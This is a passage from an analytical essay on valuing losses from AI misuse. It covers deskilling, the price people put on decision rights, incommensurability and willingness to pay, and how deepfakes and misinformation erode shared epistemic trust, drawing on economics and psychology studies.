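The tenant has lost her say in a decision about her own home. Autonomy in this sense means making the choice, or at least having a part in it, and an appeal would have given her a part.

Autonomy can also mean being free of someone else's power over the choice. An employer might secretly use AI to read every message its staff send and score each person for loyalty, but never act on the scores. The staff would make the same choices as before, but the employer could use what it knows against any of them whenever it liked. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, which means living under another's power to interfere at will, even if the interference never comes, as a slave with a kindly master does.

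In a third sense, autonomy requires the skill to make the choice. A doctor who has relied on AI for years may have the right to overrule it and work for an employer who would never object, but she may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong.

These losses need different remedies. A right of appeal helps the tenant but not the staff, who have no decision to appeal and don't know anyone is watching. A law against secret monitoring would protect the staff but would not restore the doctor's skill. An analyst who asks people to price "autonomy" without saying which loss is meant will get a mix of answers about different losses.

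### What happens to skill when AI does the work

Researchers have measured loss of skill far more than the other two losses. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. The centres introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. Nineteen experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

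That is a large drop, but it may not be a loss of skill, for reasons given in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The doctors also did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination or significantly fewer advanced growths, though one would expect such declines if they had become worse at looking.

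A Norwegian trial found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but once it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

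Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, but their trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

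Randomised experiments are better at isolating the effect of AI, though most are very short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people practise fractions with or without a chatbot, then took the chatbot away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. People who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, but this comparison was not randomised because participants chose how to use the chatbot. The session lasted about 15 minutes and correct answers earned no extra pay, so irritation at losing the chatbot may explain some of the difference between those who had used it and those who had not.

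Longer workplace studies give mixed results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts most, but on a later task without it, the juniors did no better on average than colleagues who had never had it. Senior lawyers got most of the lasting benefit. Customer-support agents, by contrast, kept part of their improvement when their AI system broke down. The best evidence on the effects of many years of use may be older. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports on accountants who had used automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

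People probably lose skill, or never gain it, when AI replaces their practice, but nobody knows how much they lose over a career. This makes the third step of pricing, from exposure to effect, difficult, though the valuation itself can be fairly ordinary. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is unavailable for 2% of them. If the Polish figures hold, in about 12 of those 200 patients the doctors will miss adenomas they would once have found. The hospital can price the extra cancers and set them against those the AI prevents on other days.

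That sum covers the patients' loss but not the doctor's. She has become less able to judge for herself and more dependent on the company that supplies the software. The cost of retraining her is a reasonable price for the lost skill if she can still regain it and someone is left to teach her.

### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to price the choice itself, apart from anything a person gains by choosing well. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz did this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Their experiment had two parts:

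1. A participant could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to a partner. More effort cost more but made success likelier. She stated the least effort from the partner that would persuade her to hand over. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.
2. Each option amounted to a lottery, with known chances of known sums. The researchers later showed her both lotteries as plain gambles, with no decision attached, and found the smallest certain payment she would take in place of each.

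For a participant who cared only about money, the two payments would have been equal. On average, the lottery from handing over the decision was worth 16.7% more than the one from keeping it, because participants insisted on better terms before they would give up the decision.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz in which participants saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or a partner, would answer it correctly (Owens et al., 2012 working paper). Participants then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered one question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly. Suppose a woman gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%. By her estimates, the bet on herself is worth $10 on average and the bet on her partner $11, so she gives up an average of $1 if she bets on herself.

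Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, although by their own estimates this would have made them the most money only 56.4% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings, or between $0.62 and $1.19 according to the working paper. Asking for the estimates first separates a taste for control from overconfidence, since someone who overrates her quiz skills also bets on herself too often, but in the belief that it will earn her more.

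Freundt, Herz and Kopp simplified the test in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). They found two lotteries that a person liked equally, so that she had nothing to gain by picking one herself. Then they measured how much she would pay to pick instead of letting someone else pick for her. The average across 1,422 people was 5.0% of the lottery's expected value, but people differed: 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose.

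### What a small bet cannot measure

These percentages can't be reliably applied to the tenant. If her benefit is worth £9,000 a year, 5% is £450, but that figure extrapolates from a small bet to a home and has several other problems.

Everyone in these experiments decided whether to hand over the choice. A man who paid a stranger to pick his lottery still controlled who made the decision. The tenant had no such control, so even the 27.1% who dislike choosing might object to being treated as she was. If an analyst includes their negative payments in the average price of a choice, the tenant's loss is valued lower because other people willingly gave up a decision.

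The experiments also leave out standing, meaning what a person is entitled to demand of others. Unlike a partner in a quiz, a council owes its tenant reasons and a hearing. If the council paid her £450 and still refused to hear her, it would have compensated her for the inconvenience without acknowledging her right to be heard.

Domination is even less like anything tested in the laboratory. The partner's power ends with the session, and the employer's secret scores involve no decision that the staff could pay to keep. Wages don't measure the harm of secret scoring either, because people may demand higher pay to work under open surveillance, but not under surveillance they don't know about.

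Experiments on people's motives give conflicting hints about whether domination matters to them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three reasons for wanting control, in France and Japan: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. Taken at face value, this means that people would pay nothing extra to be free of someone else's will. But Freundt and colleagues found that people would pay about twice as much to keep a choice from another person as to keep it from a coin toss, so who or what decides seems to matter. Neither study used an AI system as the decision maker, and people might see one as more like a coin or more like an official.

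### No common unit, and no comparison at all

Better experiments could fix some of these faults, but several philosophers think the search for a price is mistaken in principle because autonomy and money are incommensurable. "Incommensurable" can mean that two things have no common unit or, more strongly, that they cannot be compared at all, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

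The weaker claim still allows people to compare losses. Most people would say that cutting off a thousand tenants with no appeal is worse than sending a thousand letters a day late. They can judge this without a common unit, even though they could not say whether it is 50 or 500 times worse. Ruth Chang, who edited *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), distinguishes the two claims for this reason. She also argues that things can be compared only in some particular respect. A council can ask whether an appeal or a swimming pool would do more for its residents' welfare, but it makes no sense to ask which is better without specifying in what respect.

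Joseph Raz defends the stronger claim in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. He tests for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose a councillor thinks that neither the appeals office nor the pool is better, and the plan for the pool then gains a sauna. If the original options were equal, the pool with the sauna would have to be better than the appeals office. If the councillor still thinks that neither is better, the original options were not equal.

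An economist can reply that the councillor hasn't yet worked out which she prefers. That is surely true of many hard choices, but it is less convincing when she knows all the facts and has thought about them for months. Chang accepts that such cases exist but disagrees with Raz about what they show. She thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Even on her view, no single price captures the comparison.

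In practice, that may leave the analyst with a range. The councillor might be sure that an appeals office is worth more than £100,000 a year and less than £50 million, but find that no figure in between is the right one. That range is enough to approve an office that costs £80,000 a year and reject one that costs £60 million. If the office costs £5 million, a precise answer from a cost-benefit analysis would be more precise than the values it is based on.

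Raz has another argument, about what refusing a price means. If a stranger offers a man money to leave his wife for a month, the man may be insulted, however large the offer. Raz thinks that this refusal is part of being a husband or a friend. It shows that the man won't treat his wife's company as something to exchange for cash. He may well take a job that keeps him away for a month, so the refusal doesn't show that he ranks marriage above any amount of money.

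Elizabeth Anderson develops a similar idea into a wider theory in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). People value things in different ways, such as by using, respecting, loving or admiring them, and she thinks a market price suits only things that are properly for use. Sunstein (2021) makes much the same distinction in *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, and accepts that even a measure of how pleasant and purposeful people's lives are might not capture it. But he defends putting a monetary value on parents' anguish at a child's death, because a regulator has to weigh costs against benefits.

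His defence is good when the number only helps to set a budget, because an official who uses the value of a statistical life is not selling anyone's life. Raz's and Anderson's objections have more force when money would replace the thing being valued, as when the council pays its tenant instead of hearing her, than when the council estimates what appeals are worth in order to decide how many staff to hire.

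Other people who say that autonomy has no price mean that it is worth more than any amount of money. A woman who insists that no sum could justify secret surveillance has compared the two and ranked freedom from surveillance higher. Her view is clear but very demanding. Taken literally, it requires a government to spend its whole budget on preventing surveillance before it spends anything on hospitals.

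### Trades that people refuse to consider

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react to such trades. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought badly of the administrator if he chose the other needs, and they thought worse of him for saving the boy after long thought than for saving him at once. When he instead had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver, long thought raised their opinion of him.

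Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money, and the second a tragic trade-off because it sets two sacred values against each other. People who had read about the taboo choice were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, as if to cleanse themselves of the thought.

This helps explain the protest answers in surveys. A respondent who refuses to say how much money she would accept to give up the chance to appeal may find the question offensive, and may care about that chance more than most people do.

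But a refusal in a survey doesn't establish that the value is beyond comparison. The hospital's other needs include equipment that saves other children, and Tetlock found that people tolerate a taboo trade-off more readily when it is described in such terms. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca named these "protected values", and Baron later found with Sarah Leshner that many people give up an absolute position when asked to think of counterexamples. Someone who says that officials must never monitor citizens in secret may make an exception for someone building a bomb. The value still matters to that person but is no longer absolute, so an analyst can ask about less extreme cases.

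### Whether a budget reveals a price

Economists often answer that governments put a price on everything, whether they admit it or not. Suppose the council spends £2 million a year on staff who overturn 1,000 wrong decisions, or £2,000 per decision. It then refuses to spend another £3 million to overturn 500 more, at £6,000 each. It has acted as if correcting one wrong decision were worth between £2,000 and £6,000.

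The arithmetic is right, and it applies to anyone who controls a budget. Whether the result is a valuation depends on how the council made the decision. If councillors had these figures in front of them and would have paid for the extra staff at £3,000 a case, we can infer something from the range about what they think a correction is worth. But if they copied last year's budget, ran out of money, or wanted to avoid a row with the software supplier, the range only describes what happened, and we can't infer from it what anyone believes a correction is worth.

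A real valuation should also be fairly stable from one decision to the next, but implied prices often aren't. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and her co-authors compared 587 ways of saving lives in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. These implied prices differ too much to reflect a real valuation of a year of life.

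Even a deliberate decision can be hard to interpret. Sunstein gives a stylised example of a rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. It costs $1.2 billion a year, prevents $200 million in injuries and damage, and saves 60 lives, which the government values at $9 million each. On those figures, the costs exceed the benefits. Most of the victims are small children, many of them hit by their own parents, and the cameras also make driving easier for everybody. If the government adopts the rule anyway, it appears to value a life at about $17 million or more. That figure reflects those other facts too, so it would be wrong to use it as the price of a life in a rule about workplace accidents.

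An implied price is most useful for exposing inconsistency. The United States could have saved many more people by moving money from its most expensive ways of saving lives to its cheapest. That reasoning has limits when applied to rights. If the council aimed for the most corrections per pound, it would review the simple cases and turn away tenants with complicated lives, whose files take longest to read. A right to review exists partly to prevent this.

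### Whose willingness to pay should count

Even if autonomy can be priced, it may not belong in a cost-benefit analysis. Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that people's moral concerns do belong in one. They imagine a man called John who suffers when dolphins suffer. A rule that protects dolphins makes John better off, so an agency that totals people's gains and losses has no reason to leave out his gain. They think the best available measure of that gain is what he would pay for the rule.

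They admit that this sounds jarring, because nobody normally decides what is right by asking what people will pay for it. But they limit their claim. They accept that the main reason to protect dolphins is the dolphins, and that the law sometimes forbids agencies to count a moral concern at all. They would also leave out anyone who would pay on principle but would feel no loss if dolphins died.

US regulators have already reasoned in this way. For a rule on wheelchair access to buildings, officials pointed out that the benefits would exceed the costs if the average American without a disability would pay a very small amount for it. For a rule against rape in prisons, they used a survey in which people outside prison would pay more than $300,000 to prevent one case.

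Posner and Sunstein's strongest argument is that critics who say moral gains have no price have not satisfactorily explained how strict a rule should be. The US Securities and Exchange Commission made companies disclose whether their products contain minerals that finance atrocities, at a cost of about $5 billion. It judged this reasonable because Congress had asked for such a rule. Posner and Sunstein ask what the commission should have done if a slightly more effective rule had cost $50 billion, or a slightly weaker one $1 billion.

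The economist Dan Acland argued in 2021 that willingness to pay suits only matters that individual consumers should settle, and that rights are not among them. How much cleaner a river should be may depend on what residents would pay for it, but a prisoner's right not to be raped does not depend on what strangers would pay to prevent it, and would be the same if the survey had produced $300 instead of $300,000.

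The philosopher Mark Sagoff illustrated a similar distinction in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He asked his students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in a Californian wilderness. Many said they would visit the resort and few said they would visit the wilderness, but nearly all opposed the resort. Many would have paid as consumers for something they thought was wrong as citizens.

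### A ban on manipulation and a right to human review

The two positions lead to different analyses of a ban on manipulative AI. Suppose the ban would cost £90 million a year and save users £30 million that apps trick them into spending. On those figures alone, it fails. Suppose also that 50 million adults would each pay £2 a year for the ban because they are upset that companies exploit lonely people. Posner and Sunstein would add that £100 million to the benefits, and the ban would pass.

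They would also have to count people who oppose the ban. If five million people like these apps, or hate state bans, and would each pay £10 to stop this one, the net benefit falls to £80 million and the ban fails again. Some of those five million may like the apps because the apps manipulated them. And if half the £100 million comes from people who object on principle but would not be distressed, Posner and Sunstein's own rule removes another £50 million, though a survey of willingness to pay alone cannot identify those people.

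Under Acland's position, the analysis would still include the £30 million, since what people spend on apps is a consumer matter, but the wrongness of manipulation would be left to the legislature. The ban would then not depend on how many people are upset. But before the analysis starts, somebody has to decide which part of the harm is a consumer matter, and the companies will say that all of it is.

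A right to human review is a harder case for Posner and Sunstein. European data protection law gives people this right for many fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Suppose that human review would cost £50 million a year for pensioners and the same for people on parole, or £1 per adult for each group. Suppose also that adults in a survey were willing to pay an average of £1.50 for the pensioners' reviews and 40p for the parolees'. If the right depended on those amounts, only pensioners would get it, because the public likes them more.

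Posner and Sunstein could answer that the parolees' own losses also count, and for more than a stranger's sympathy. But parolees are often poor, and Sunstein himself accepts that willingness to pay understates poor people's losses. Counting sympathy can make the result worse for an unpopular group than for a popular one, even when both suffer the same injury. Acland's position on whether the right should exist seems better.

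The tenant's right to a review leaves open how good the review should be. A council might be able to review every decision within 30 days for £50 million, or within five days for £500 million. A tenant who waits a month may fall into debt or lose her home, and an analyst can estimate how many evictions the faster review would prevent and what each one costs. The council can use these ordinary prices to choose the speed without asking what her neighbours would pay for her to be heard.

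## Erosion of epistemic trust: a shared stock that no one owns

An analyst can at least ask the council's tenant what she has lost, but when AI misuse damages epistemic trust, most of the people who lose something never notice. Everyone who answers a telephone relies on familiar voices as evidence of who is calling, and they share that evidence roughly as a town shares a lake. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the government could claim compensation on everyone's behalf, but nobody can make such a claim for the reliability of voices.

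### Trust that tracks trustworthiness

Less trust is sometimes a gain. If the grandmother now calls her grandson back before sending money, she trusts voices less and is safer for it. Epistemic trust is well-founded reliance, so it depends on how well people's trust matches the reliability of their sources.

Psychologists separate this skill from a general habit of doubt with a method called signal detection theory. Let H be the share of fake items that a reader calls fake, and F the share of true items that she wrongly calls fake. Then

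d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The first number, d′, measures how well she tells fake from true, and is zero if she is guessing. The second, c, is negative if she leans towards answering "fake" and positive if she leans towards "true".

Suppose a reader calls 69% of fake items and 31% of true items fake. Her d′ is 1 and her c is 0. After a month of alarming articles about AI, she calls 84% of fake items and 50% of true items fake. Her d′ is still 1, but her c is now −0.5. She catches more fakes only because she doubts everything more. Whether that helps her depends on what share of the items she sees are fake.

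| Share of items that are fake | Mistakes per 100 items, before | Mistakes per 100 items, after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 48 |
| 50% | 31 | 33 |
| 80% | 31 | 23 |

Her new suspicion helps only if more than about 56% of what she reads is fake. But the table treats all mistakes as equally bad. Believing one cloned voice can cost $8,000, and ringing back to check a real one takes only a minute, so a lot of suspicion on the telephone may be sensible.

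Most surveys only ask people how much they trust the news. A drop in reported trust could reflect better judgement or a new habit of doubt, and an analyst who cannot tell which does not know whether there is a loss to price.

### From fakes to doubt about real things

AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce, and people are poor at spotting them. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes tests in which one group recognised 58% of AI-generated images of everyday scenes, and another recognised 40% of those showing what the researchers call special scenarios. When asked, 70% of the first group and 89% of the second said that if they cannot decide, they assume an image is AI-generated. The researchers interpret this as a crisis of trust. But the second group had called most of the AI images real, so either they were often confident but wrong, or they did not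 describe their own habits very accurately.

Experiments give better evidence that doubt spreads from fakes to genuine material. In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and an image generator could produce a false report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making art, and the third watched nothing. Everyone then judged eight news items, half of them false.

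The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, enough to move someone from a 50% chance of calling it fake to about 54%. The effect was much the same for true and false items, and people became no better at telling them apart (d′ was 0.14 with the video and 0.12 without it). A separate comparison of response bias (c) across the groups found no significant difference, so the evidence for a general shift towards doubt is fairly weak. The art video had no significant effect.

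Labels may not prevent the spillover. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants videos that were clearly disclosed as AI-generated, and the rest videos made by people. Both groups then watched further videos, all made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos first were more doubtful about the later videos and less confident in their own judgements.

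Honest producers bear part of the cost. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which readers trusted AI-written text less mainly when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human content. Online bookshops offer such a mix, and readers may suspect any title whose origin they cannot check. Suppose readers would pay $20 for a book by a person and $5 for one by a machine, and think that 30% of the books on offer are machine-made. They will then pay $15.50 for any of them, so an author who wrote every word herself loses $4.50 a copy.

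### When a liar can call the evidence fake

If people know anyone can forge a video, someone caught on a real one can say it is a forgery. Researchers call the benefit of this lie the liar's dividend. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested it with 182 people in Germany. Each saw genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech and was told of an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or claimed the video was a deepfake, a fake made with AI.

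On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one politician scored 4.39 with the false claim and 2.97 with the apology. The other scored 4.07 and 3.01. People who read the false claim were more inclined to think the video was fake, but this explained only about a sixth of the benefit. Much of the rest may have arisen because the apology confirmed the charge. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it cannot show how much the lie helps compared with saying nothing. Grohmann and colleagues discuss earlier American experiments in which the tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

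The lie had no significant effect on people's trust in the media, so a price based on media trust would put the harm at zero, even though voters had been misled about a real event.

People can also reject a fake for poor reasons. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) classified the comments on an AI-generated recording that circulated during the war in Sudan. Of these, 37% expressed distrust of the source, 15.1% expressed support for the person in the recording, and only 10.3% mentioned AI. Someone who dismisses a forged recording because he supports the general in it is right this time, but he would probably dismiss a genuine one on the same political grounds.

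There is less evidence that people give up trying to tell true from false altogether. The Reuters Institute (2026), which has surveyed news audiences for more than a decade, reports disengagement and cynicism this year, but also openness to new sources. Many of the Canadians who watched the disinformation video said they no longer knew what to believe. People might say this before giving up, but nobody followed up with these viewers to see whether they did.

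### Where trust resembles an ecosystem

Economists who price nature already deal with something that builds up slowly and that no one person owns. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, treat trust as a stock of this kind. In their model it changes over time according to

dT/dt = ξR − δ × I × F − μT

Here T is the stock of trust, R is whatever rebuilds it, I is the share of people's attention that goes to low-quality content, and F is the flow of information. μ is the rate at which trust fades if nobody renews it, and the remaining letters set how strong each effect is.

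Suppose repair adds 10 units of trust a year, damage removes 2, and a tenth of the stock fades each year (μ = 0.1). Trust then settles at 80, where the net gain of 8 units a year equals the 8 that fade. If a large increase in fakes raises the damage to 6, trust falls gradually towards 40. It takes about seven years to fall halfway, to 60, so a survey taken in the first year would miss most of the loss.

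Zhang and Zhang warn that heavy pollution can push a society into a low-trust trap, much as a clear lake can turn murky and stay that way. The equation alone does not produce a trap, because trust climbs back to 80 once the damage returns to 2. A trap would require repair to depend on trust. Suppose repair drops from 10 to 2 when trust falls below 50, because people who no longer believe newspapers stop paying for reporters. Trust then falls past 50 and continues to zero. When the damage later returns to 2, repair only just offsets it, and trust stays at zero. Nobody has established whether real trust has such a threshold, or where it lies. If it does, one more fake might do almost no damage or a great deal, and beyond some point extra consumption might not make up for the loss.

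Trust is also like a wetland because it protects people who pay nothing for it. If reporters expose a builder who was about to put up a block of flats with forged safety certificates, the people who would have lived there benefit even if they never read a newspaper. The newspaper cannot charge them for this, so its sales understate what its reliability is worth.

Trust is harder to put into units than nature. Ecologists can count a forest's species and measure its area, even though no single number describes its health. Grohmann and colleagues measured trust by how strongly people agreed with two statements on a five-point scale, while Tulin and colleagues used people's judgements of eight headlines. No formula converts one measure into the other, and a country's stock of trust might rise on one and fall on the other.

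### People look for better sources

The comparison with nature fails in an important way because people respond to a loss of trust by finding new ways to check what they are told, whereas a forest has no comparable response when its birds disappear. For example, families agree on a password for emergencies, and a bank rings customers back on a number it already has.

A field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, shows readers doing this. In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, gave 17,199 readers one of two quizzes. Some readers had to say which of two pictures AI had generated, and others had to say where photographs had been taken. The first group got 28% of the answers right, barely better than guessing among the four options, and the second group got 88% right.

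The AI quiz raised readers' worry about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical gap between one reader and the average). It lowered their trust in every news source they were asked about, including the newspaper, by about 0.05 standard deviations overall, or 0.1 according to the working paper. Yet they visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days, and five months later about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

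Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which AI makes every source less accurate, but a trustworthy source can prevent some of that loss. Suppose false stories rise from 2% to 4% in a newspaper and from 20% to 40% in a social media feed. A reader should trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 18 percentage points to 36, so a subscription is worth more.

Nearly all the quiz-takers already subscribed to a respected newspaper, and the extra visits came from heavy readers. Light readers, who may need a reliable source more, did not change their habits. In a follow-up survey of a different group in February 2026, the quiz had no lasting effect on concern about misinformation. The experiment is good evidence that some people respond to doubt by looking for better information, but weak evidence about people who never had a newspaper they trusted.

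Campante and colleagues also estimate that the quiz would earn the newspaper an extra €456,000 a year from subscribers who stayed. British officials have valued trust through company profits. That method would price the quiz as a gain in trust, even though the quiz lowered trust.

The cost of checking is a better place to start. Suppose 100 million adults each spend ten minutes a month confirming calls and messages they would once have believed, and their time is worth $20 an hour. That comes to $4 billion a year. This probably understates the whole loss, because some fakes still get through and some people doubt true messages without checking them. But analysts could measure the cost of checking with ordinary surveys of how people spend their time, without having to put a price on trust.

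### A price with the wrong sign

An economist might instead ask each person what reliable information is worth to them and add up the answers. This can go badly wrong for something people share, as an experiment on social media shows. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, recruited American college students in the summer of 2023, and their final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each user to value four weeks without the platform in three situations:

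1. The user deactivates their own account, and everyone else stays.
2. The user deactivates after the researchers have offered all participating students at the university money to do the same.
3. All participating students deactivate together, including the user.

The choices could have real consequences. The researchers told students they would pay one person at each university to quit alone, and would carry out a mass deactivation wherever they recruited two-thirds of the students. In the third situation, users could ask for money or offer it.

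| Situation | TikTok, average | Instagram, average |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Quitting after others have been asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user by the usual measure, but the same users would have paid $24 to give it up if everyone else had to give it up too.

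A little algebra shows that the two answers are consistent. Set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero. Let u₁ be the value of using it while others do, and u₀ the value of staying off it while others use it. The third situation gives u₁ = −$24. The first gives u₁ − u₀ = $55, so u₀ is −$79. The average user was worse off because TikTok existed, but would have been even worse off as the only one to leave. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

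A general dislike of technology companies, or of seeing other people on their phones, is not the main explanation for this result. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with map apps, where nobody feels left out. Users still wanted a large payment in exchange for everyone losing their maps.

A better reason for caution is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without the platform. In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same economists report that the $24 rises to $43 when they include students who do not use TikTok.

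Information can trap people in the same way. Employers used to learn something about applicants from how carefully they wrote their cover letters. Once most applicants use AI, every letter is polished and employers learn little from them. An applicant might want $50 to give up AI alone, because her letter would then look worse than the others, but she might pay $20 for all applicants to give it up. An economist who asks only what she would accept to give it up alone will record a benefit of $50, even though the applicant would prefer that no one used it.

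Brynjolfsson and his colleagues valued generative AI at $172 billion a year by asking people only about losing access individually. If $60 of the average $124.50 a month came from the cost of being without AI when others have it, AI's existence would be worth about $89 billion a year to users. Nobody has asked the collective question, about everyone losing AI at once, and the result could be closer to the one for maps than the one for TikTok.

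The price an individual would pay can also be too low, because it leaves out the benefit to other people. If a reader spends ten minutes exposing a fake video, she might spare herself and 50,000 other people 10 cents' worth of confusion each. Her checking is worth $5,000 to the others, but she would pay only 10 cents for it, so she probably won't bother. Zhang and Zhang count this as one of three ways markets for information fail.

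Both errors suggest that researchers should survey people about a change that affects everyone, such as a national programme to make recordings verifiable, funded by a tax that everyone would pay. In the Exxon Valdez survey, respondents voted on one such plan for the whole coast.

### What existing figures capture

No such survey of epistemic trust seems to exist. Kazemi and Mihalcea (2023) write in *Misinformation as Information Pollution* that there are "no good public estimates" of what misinformation costs. They repeat a 2019 figure of $78 billion a year for fake news worldwide, including $39 billion in stock market losses, $17 billion from financial misinformation, and $9 billion each for public health and reputation management. Some of these parts cover the whole world and others only the United States, so they can't validly be added together, which is the fifth step. The total also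 includes nothing for the loss of trust itself.

Other researchers have valued trust more carefully, although not the kind that AI misuse mainly threatens. In *Well-Being and Trust in the Workplace* (2011), the Canadian economist John Helliwell and his co-author Haifang Huang used the life-satisfaction method described earlier. They found that a rise of about a tenth of the scale in workers' trust in their managers was associated with as much extra life satisfaction as a rise of more than 30% in income. This estimate includes the pleasure and security of working with people one can rely on, which output does not measure. But people who trust their managers may simply be more cheerful, which would make the estimated value of trust too high.

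The third step, from exposure to effect, is weaker still, because nobody has shown that AI fakes lower trust in managers. An analyst could easily overlook this gap and attribute a large cost to the German quiz, which took four minutes. If trust has a standard deviation of about 2 points on a ten-point scale, the quiz's effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point, worth about 2.7% of income at Helliwell and Huang's rate. For 100 million workers earning $40,000 a year, that comes to $106 billion a year.

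In *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc estimated how trust affects income per head. To estimate how trusting a country's people were in the past, they used the attitudes of Americans whose ancestors had left that country at different times. They calculated that income per head in 2000 would have been about 6% higher in Britain, and more than six times as high in Africa, if people there had inherited as much trust as Swedes. The African figure is hard to believe as an effect of trust alone.

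Helliwell and Huang hold income constant, so their estimate excludes the loss of income that Algan and Cahuc measure, and the two could in principle be added. But Algan and Cahuc study whether people think most others can be trusted, an attitude that families pass on over generations. The third step is again the weakest, because a person can stop believing videos and still trust her neighbours.

In *Fault Lines* (2023), the Council of Canadian Academies, which assembles expert panels for the Canadian government, estimated the harm done by false beliefs about Covid-19. Its panel modelled what would have happened between March and November 2021 if people who thought the disease was a hoax or an exaggeration had been vaccinated as soon as they were eligible. About 2,800 fewer people would have died, and hospitals would have saved about $300 million.

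Unlike the others, this estimate has a clear chain from a belief to a death. It covers the harm to health from one set of falsehoods but leaves out any lasting damage to trust in doctors. The $300 million covers hospital costs and puts no price on the deaths. At $10 million each, the deaths would add $28 billion, more than 90 times the hospital costs. The third step is again the weakest, because some people who called the pandemic a hoax may already have distrusted the government and would have refused the vaccine whatever they had read.

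Zhang and Zhang come closest to modeling the shared stock itself. Their information pollution index combines four parts, each weighted by its effect on welfare: the share of attention that goes to low-quality content, the welfare lost, the decline in trust, and the gap between tools that generate fakes and tools that detect them. They also define a shadow price for trust, the welfare society would gain from one more unit of the stock. They never estimate this price, so their weakest step is the fourth, valuation. They tested the index only in a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers.

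The index also counts any fall in trust as damage. In the simulation, making it easier for consumers to check content raised welfare by 1.6% and lowered trust by a quarter. People who check more may need to trust less, which is a loss only if one values trust whether or not it is well founded.

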